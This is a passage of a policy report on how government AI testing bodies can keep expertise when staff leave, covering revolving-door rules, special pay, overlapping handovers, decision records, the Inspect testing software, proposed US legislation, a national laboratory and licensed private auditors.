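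Shares are a bigger problem in AI than in most fields, because a researcher who joined a developer early may own a stake worth far more than a government salary. The American exemption covers no more than $15,000 in publicly traded shares, so someone with a large stake must either sell it or stay out of decisions that would affect the company. US law lets officials defer tax on the gains when the government requires a sale, which makes selling a little easier. But it doesn't compensate them for later growth, and a recruit who sells just before the shares double gives up a large gain for a year or two of public service. A recruit who keeps the shares and steps aside avoids that loss, but the testing body then has fewer people who can examine that company's models.

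### What strict rules cost

Until April 2014, many of the SEC's middle managers were exempt from the one-year limit. The SEC had argued that the limit made it hard to recruit talented people from industry, according to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*. Duchin and Wang cite a later study that found SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions after stricter rules applied to them, which suggests that the earlier freedom to leave had made some of them more cautious.

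Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that officials also change their careers to avoid such limits. In records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, they found 35 agencies where an unusual number of staff earned just under the threshold. On average, 31% of these agencies' staff gave up pay to stay below it, about $11,000 each. At the SEC, this clustering appeared only after the exemption ended. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behaviour among US congressional staff, whose one-year limit starts at 75% of a Congress member's salary.

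Officials stay below the threshold partly by accepting fewer promotions, which could be a serious problem for a small testing body. Its best engineer might turn down the job of team leader to remain free to contact the agency after leaving. A rule meant to protect independence would then make a senior post harder to fill.

Agencies where salaries clustered in this way also imposed 51% fewer regulations than others. This gap may not reflect leniency, because the agencies differ in many other ways. Many of those with clustered salaries are financial regulators, whose work has little in common with that of, say, the Department of Veterans Affairs. Kalmenovitz and colleagues described their evidence that officials respond to outside jobs as "causal" in the July draft, but as "systematic" in an October 2023 draft.

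They also used a model to estimate that removing the one-year limit would raise recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) summarises an earlier version of the work, which estimated that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2% and recruitment by 0.14%. On these figures, stricter rules would reduce recruitment very little.

That conclusion may not hold for AI specialists. The estimates describe federal employees in general, most of whom will never get an offer from an AI company, and they concern a limit on contact. A ban on working for AI companies would cost much more. An engineer who could earn $250,000 a year at a developer but works in government for two years at $100,000 a year gives up $300,000. If a ban then led to a year without work, the total would rise to $550,000. The government could pay the engineer's government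 salary during the ban, but the engineer would still lose $150,000 that year, and the testing body would be spending $100,000 on someone who no longer works there.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency, but they warn that their results alone don't justify restricting examiners' later jobs. Restrictions could discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Lucca and colleagues give a similar warning about bank regulators, who already struggle to keep their best-educated staff (Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*).

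The best compromise probably differs by job. A limit on contacting their old agency hardly affects engineers who leave to train models at a company, since they rarely have to lobby anyone. It affects former directors and advisers much more, because the company may have hired them for their contacts, but their contacts could also do the most harm. A long limit on lobbying by senior people, while letting engineers move freely, would therefore protect independence without deterring many of the specialists that testing bodies lack.

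Protecting the tests requires a different safeguard, because a former tester can help a company prepare for them without contacting anyone in government. When a tester leaves for a developer, the testing body can write new questions for the tests that person knew. This takes staff time and makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones, but it doesn't stop anyone from taking the job.

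## Which measures keep knowledge when staff leave?

Pairing staff, overlapping their jobs and writing down the reasons for decisions can preserve much of what a departing specialist knows, and none of these requires a new law. Higher pay may delay some departures, but no government can match what AI companies pay their best researchers. Establishing the agency in law and giving it steadier funding mostly protect the agency itself, and its experts can still leave. Researchers have found that strict procedures reduce the harm from turnover in shops, but the work there is much more routine than testing AI models.

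### Higher pay

New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum that nearly all US government employees can earn, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Governments often respond with special pay scales, as AISI has. NIST can already appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal rules, and a bill in the House of Representatives would let NIST's AI centre appoint 15 more, with salaries up to the vice president's.

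Suppose, in round numbers, that the ordinary maximum salary is $200,000, the special maximum is $290,000, and a company would pay a new PhD $400,000 and a senior researcher $1 million. The special salary closes 45% of the gap between the ordinary maximum and the company's offer for the new PhD, but only 11% for the senior researcher. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a raise changes the decisions only of people who were already close to staying, so special pay should do more to keep early-career engineers than to keep senior ones.

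Other agencies' experience fits the idea that higher pay helps keep staff, but doesn't show how much. Congress has let the Treasury office that examines banks set its own salaries since 1989. The office still lost many examiners, though more might have left on ordinary pay. The US nuclear regulator's staffing improved while it was paying inspectors to stay, and some specialists left the EU AI Office for AISI, which pays better. Other causes could explain both.

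Special pay can also cause problems. A tester who narrowly misses one of the 15 places may resent earning far less than a colleague who got one. An expert on the higher salary would probably come under the one-year limit on contacting the agency after leaving, which some federal officials have given up pay to avoid. The centre would also need the money to pay these salaries. Fifteen salaries of $290,000 come to about $4.4 million, or 44% of the US centre's $10 million appropriation, before pensions or computing time.

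### Technical careers and faster hiring

In many organisations, people can only earn more by managing others. An agency that works this way can lose its best tester to a management job even if nobody leaves. A technical career ladder avoids this by letting experts gain rank and pay while still doing technical work. AISI offered its chief research officer far higher pay than its director, but a ladder also needs lower ranks, for people who joined three years ago.

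A body of 30 people can offer very few promotions. It could share a career ladder with its parent agency, so that a tester promoted to another part of NIST would still be close enough to answer questions. Freedom to do interesting research can also keep people. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many leading industry researchers have sought university jobs, at much lower salaries, for that freedom. The US centre weakened this attraction when it stopped publishing its research.

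Faster hiring can give a newcomer time to learn from the person who is leaving. If a specialist gives three months' notice and the agency can hire a replacement in one, they have two months together. If hiring takes six months, the post is empty for three and they never meet. AISI's exemption from the usual hiring rules therefore helps it keep knowledge as well as attract talent. Security clearance can cancel the advantage, because a recruit who is waiting for it can't sit in on secret work.

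### Overlapping handovers

Handover notes record only what the leaver thinks to mention. A successor learns more by running an evaluation while the leaver watches and explains what looks wrong. The two can also meet the companies together, so that a developer's engineers get to know the new official before the old one leaves. The US nuclear regulator lets a new resident inspector overlap with the incumbent for up to 12 months.

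Overlap between a departing employee and their successor costs proportionally more when people don't stay long. For an engineer on £100,000 a year, three months of overlap costs £25,000, which adds 12.5% to the salary bill for a two-year stay but only about 4% for a six-year one. The agency could instead spend the £25,000 on a raise of £12,500 a year for two years. The raise is wasted if the engineer would have stayed anyway or leaves regardless, while the overlap is useful whenever the successor learns something.

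Overlap suits secondees and the EU AI Office's contract staff especially well, because their employers know the latest date they can leave. It works badly for sudden resignations. If an agency isn't hiring a successor, the leaver can hand over to a colleague, who will then have less time for other work.

### Pairing staff

An agency can prepare for sudden departures by making sure that at least two people understand each important procedure. Suppose a team of 12 has 12 tests, each of which only one person can run, and 20% of staff leave each year. If nobody trains a successor, the team should expect to have about four tests that nobody can run after two years. If two people can run each test and their departures are independent, that expected number falls to between one and two.

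If each tester spends a tenth of their time learning a colleague's test, the training takes up the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. That is a lot for a team with a backlog, and managers will be tempted to cancel the training whenever a new model arrives. They can protect it by building it into evaluations, with the learner running every third one while the colleague checks the results.

Pairing is less effective when both people are likely to leave together, for example because they started six-year contracts in the same month. Pairing a veteran with a recent recruit works better. Barriers against conflicts of interest can also limit pairing, because an agency can't pair a secondee from one company with the person who tests a rival company's model.

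### Records that give reasons

A useful decision record can fit on one page. It covers what the team decided, which alternatives it rejected and why, and what would make it reconsider. A team that drops a chemistry test might write that the answers have appeared on a public website and that new questions would make the test usable again, which a successor can check in an afternoon.

The evidence on records is mostly discouraging because people often don't read them, as Pollitt heard at the European Commission. An agency can make reading them routine by approving a new test plan only after its author has listed the relevant earlier decisions and said whether the reasons for them still hold.

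Overseers can also write down their reasoning before they know the result. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for approving frontier models, based on how the US government certifies aircraft. While a model is in training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet before release, and the company would plan an experiment for each one. A later official could learn from these documents what each test was for, and a company would find it harder to claim that a departed official had agreed to easier terms.

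Officials may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their notes. Two current proposals in Congress would exempt what developers tell the US centre from freedom-of-information requests. This would make companies more willing to put sensitive details in writing, although the public would see less. The exemption covers information from companies, so it might not protect an official's own note that a company's answer seemed evasive.

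### Inspect and shared testing software

Inspect, the testing software that AISI released in 2024, preserves part of what testers know as tests that their successors can rerun. Each test has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model works through them and which tools it can use, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Inspect also saves a log of the settings, the model's replies and its use of tools. A successor can run a 2025 test on a 2027 model, or read the old log to find out where a run went wrong.

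Because Inspect is public, people outside AISI can learn it, repair it and build tests with it. If the engineer who knows it best leaves, AISI can recruit someone who has used it elsewhere. Colleagues in other governments can help too, though the software's faults will affect all the bodies that rely on it.

Inspect preserves how the team ran a test better than why they ran it that way. The code shows that each model got ten attempts at a task, but unless somebody wrote down the reason, it doesn't show that the team chose ten because scores stopped rising after eight. A successor also can't always repeat an old test exactly, because the company may have withdrawn the model. AISI has to keep its most dangerous test questions secret, so outsiders can't preserve those for it.

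### Do standard procedures reduce the harm?

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied four years of staff turnover in the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was smaller where managers kept closely to the company's prescribed procedures, presumably because a newcomer could follow the same steps as the person who had left. Managers who enforce procedures may also be better at other parts of their job, which could explain some of the difference.

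In 30 divisions of a single agency, performance on tasks with strict rules rose with turnover up to a point and then fell (*Linking turnover to organizational performance*, 2019). This resembles March's simulation, in which a moderate flow of newcomers helped when staff quickly adopted the official view. The eventual fall also suggests that strict rules don't protect an agency from the effects of very high turnover.

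These findings probably carry over poorly to the hardest parts of AI testing. Ton and Huckman deliberately chose a setting where success depends on applying existing knowledge. A new shop worker who follows the procedure for stocking shelves has usually done the job correctly, but a new AI tester can follow every step and still report that a dangerous model is harmless, because a tool failed in a way that nobody had seen when they wrote the procedure. Strict rules might also discourage the tester from stopping to investigate.

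Procedures are more promising for the routine parts of the job, such as securing an unreleased model, recording settings, counting attempts and keeping each company's information separate. A checklist can also include every known way a test can mislead, but someone still has to notice new ones and add them.

### Former staff as advisers

Former colleagues can answer questions that no document covers, and paying them for a few days a month costs far less than a full-time salary. AISI kept Geoffrey Irving as an adviser and Jade Leung as vice-chair. An adviser can explain why a test has an odd rule, but only if somebody notices the rule and asks. The arrangement is most useful in the first year, before the adviser forgets the details and the agency replaces its tests.

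Consulting former staff is harder when they have joined AI companies. A former tester who now works for a developer could explain an old piece of code, but shouldn't learn which tests the agency plans next. Security rules can also prevent the conversation if the former employee no longer has clearance. A testing body can reduce its dependence on former staff by asking departing employees to explain its oldest tests to several colleagues and recording the discussion.

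### What two bills would change for the US centre

Representative Jay Obernolte has made two proposals to write the US centre into law, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) and a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees |
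| Experts on special pay | Up to 15 | No limit |
| Deadline for appointing a director | 3 months after the law passes | 3 months after the centre's creation |
| Role in private audits | None | Licenses the auditors and reviews their findings |
| When the provisions expire | 5 years after the law passes | 3 years after the law passes |

Neither text would let the centre itself regulate companies, though under the draft it could refer problems found in audits to the attorney general. The first bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

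The House Science Committee approved the first bill on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the bill's funding "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the centre might need more than the proposed amendments offered (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). According to Transformer, the figure was lower because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee in charge of spending.

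Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Transformer reports that a provision overriding state AI laws left the broader draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it separately.

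A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. Transformer suggests that this stability might also attract talent, which fits Gailmard and Patty's argument that people learn a job when they expect to keep it. But the bill would protect the institution much more than its staff. It gives the director no fixed term, so it would not have stopped the White House from removing Collin Burns. It sets a deadline for appointing the first director but not for filling later vacancies. It lets the director publish evaluations, which would strengthen a director's case in a dispute with the White House, but it doesn't require publication.

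Some of the bill's less noticed provisions could help the centre keep knowledge when staff leave. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress each year about gaps in the centre's staff and how to fill them. The centre could exchange staff with similar bodies in friendly countries, so a tester in London might still remember how a joint test was designed after the American colleague who designed it had left. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, a power that might have given the centre more say in the dispute over Anthropic's models.

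Even if Congress authorised $20 million for the centre, it would still decide each year how much to provide, and could keep giving it $10 million. The draft does more to make funding predictable by keeping money from Congress available until the centre spends it, and by letting the centre collect fees from auditors and large developers and spend them without asking Congress again. A manager could then offer a biologist a permanent job with more confidence. The centre would depend partly on payments from companies it tests, although the draft limits the fees to the centre's costs.

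The expiry dates weaken both proposals. Under the draft, a specialist who joined a year after the law passed would have only two years before the centre's legal basis expired. Congress might well renew it, but the specialist couldn't count on that.

### A national laboratory

A government can also keep expertise in organisations that outlast its own staff. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a national AI laboratory, which an outside organisation would run under a long-term agreement. Caltech manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA under a similar arrangement. Such laboratories can pay more than the civil service, and their researchers can keep working on a subject when a new president replaces the officials who commissioned the work.

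A small laboratory would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, more than the US centre's current appropriation. As an example of a full-scale one, the Federation cites a software laboratory with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent laboratories took about 18 months to set up, and in that time the centre could lose several of the people who would have to guide the new laboratory.

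The Federation acknowledges that some existing laboratories took on work outside their original purpose, and that critics questioned whether agencies had looked hard enough at alternatives before renewing contracts. The Energy Department drew complaints of micromanagement when it tightened its supervision. The Federation recommends frequent staff exchanges between the laboratory and the centre, which would also let staff at each learn from their counterparts before people leave.

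Companies already hold some of this expertise. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If the centre's chemists leave, Scale's staff may still know how the test works. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the centre needs its own people to judge whether the test is fair to every developer.

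### Licensed private auditors

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies do much of the overseeing. The government would authorise and supervise them, and AI companies could choose whether to take part. A company that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing private bodies could try different methods.

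The draft Great American AI Act is more compulsory. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor, according to the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, although Transformer notes that they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. In July 2026 Obernolte and others introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that would depend on a developer's size. In late August another House member, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

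Private auditors could pay more than a government and hire faster, but they would recruit from the same small group of specialists, and AI companies could outbid them too. Competition could also divide knowledge among auditors. If a developer changes auditor, the new one would lack the old one's experience with the developer's models, which the developer may prefer. Regulators could reduce this loss by requiring auditors to file their methods and reasoning with the government.

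The main objection to relying on outside auditors is that an agency without its own experts can't tell good auditors from bad ones. US procurement rules address the same problem with laboratories by requiring a department to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate a laboratory before sponsoring it.

Supervising auditors needn't require a large staff. Stein and colleagues found public bodies with about 30 people or fewer in the industries where private firms do most of the checking. But the draft gives the US centre 27 duties, only one of which is running the licensing system. For that duty alone, the centre would have to set auditors' qualifications, rule on conflicts of interest, read auditors' findings and discipline bad auditors.

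The centre would also need enough testers to repeat some of the audits. Suppose auditors evaluate 30 models a year and get six badly wrong. If the centre repeats three audits chosen at random, it has an even chance of picking at least one of the six. It will catch the mistake only if its testers are skilled enough to notice it. With private auditing, a government therefore needs fewer experts, but it still has to retain them.

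### Matching the measure to the loss

| What the agency loses | Most useful measure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at spotting misleading results | Pairing and overlapping handovers | Weak: good reasons and some practice at the US nuclear regulator, but no measured effect on AI testing |
| Reasons for past decisions | Short records that staff must consult before new work | Weak: interviews show mainly how unread records fail |
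| Test methods and old results | Shared software such as Inspect | Promising: AISI has repeated measurements over time, but may have done so with the same staff |
| Routine know-how | Standard procedures | Moderate: Ton and Huckman's retail study and a study of one agency |
| Trust between officials and companies | Joint meetings before the official leaves | Weak: mainly reasoning from how contacts work |
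| Specialists who leave for higher pay | Special pay and technical careers | Suggestive: experience at other agencies fits, but doesn't isolate the effect of pay |
| Work time while a post is empty | Faster hiring | Moderate for filling posts at AISI, weak for keeping knowledge |
| The agency itself | A basis in law and multi-year funding | Plausible: neither US proposal has been in force |
| Most of the agency's experts at once | A national laboratory or licensed auditors, with experts inside government to check them | Mixed: long use in other fields, little experience with frontier AI |
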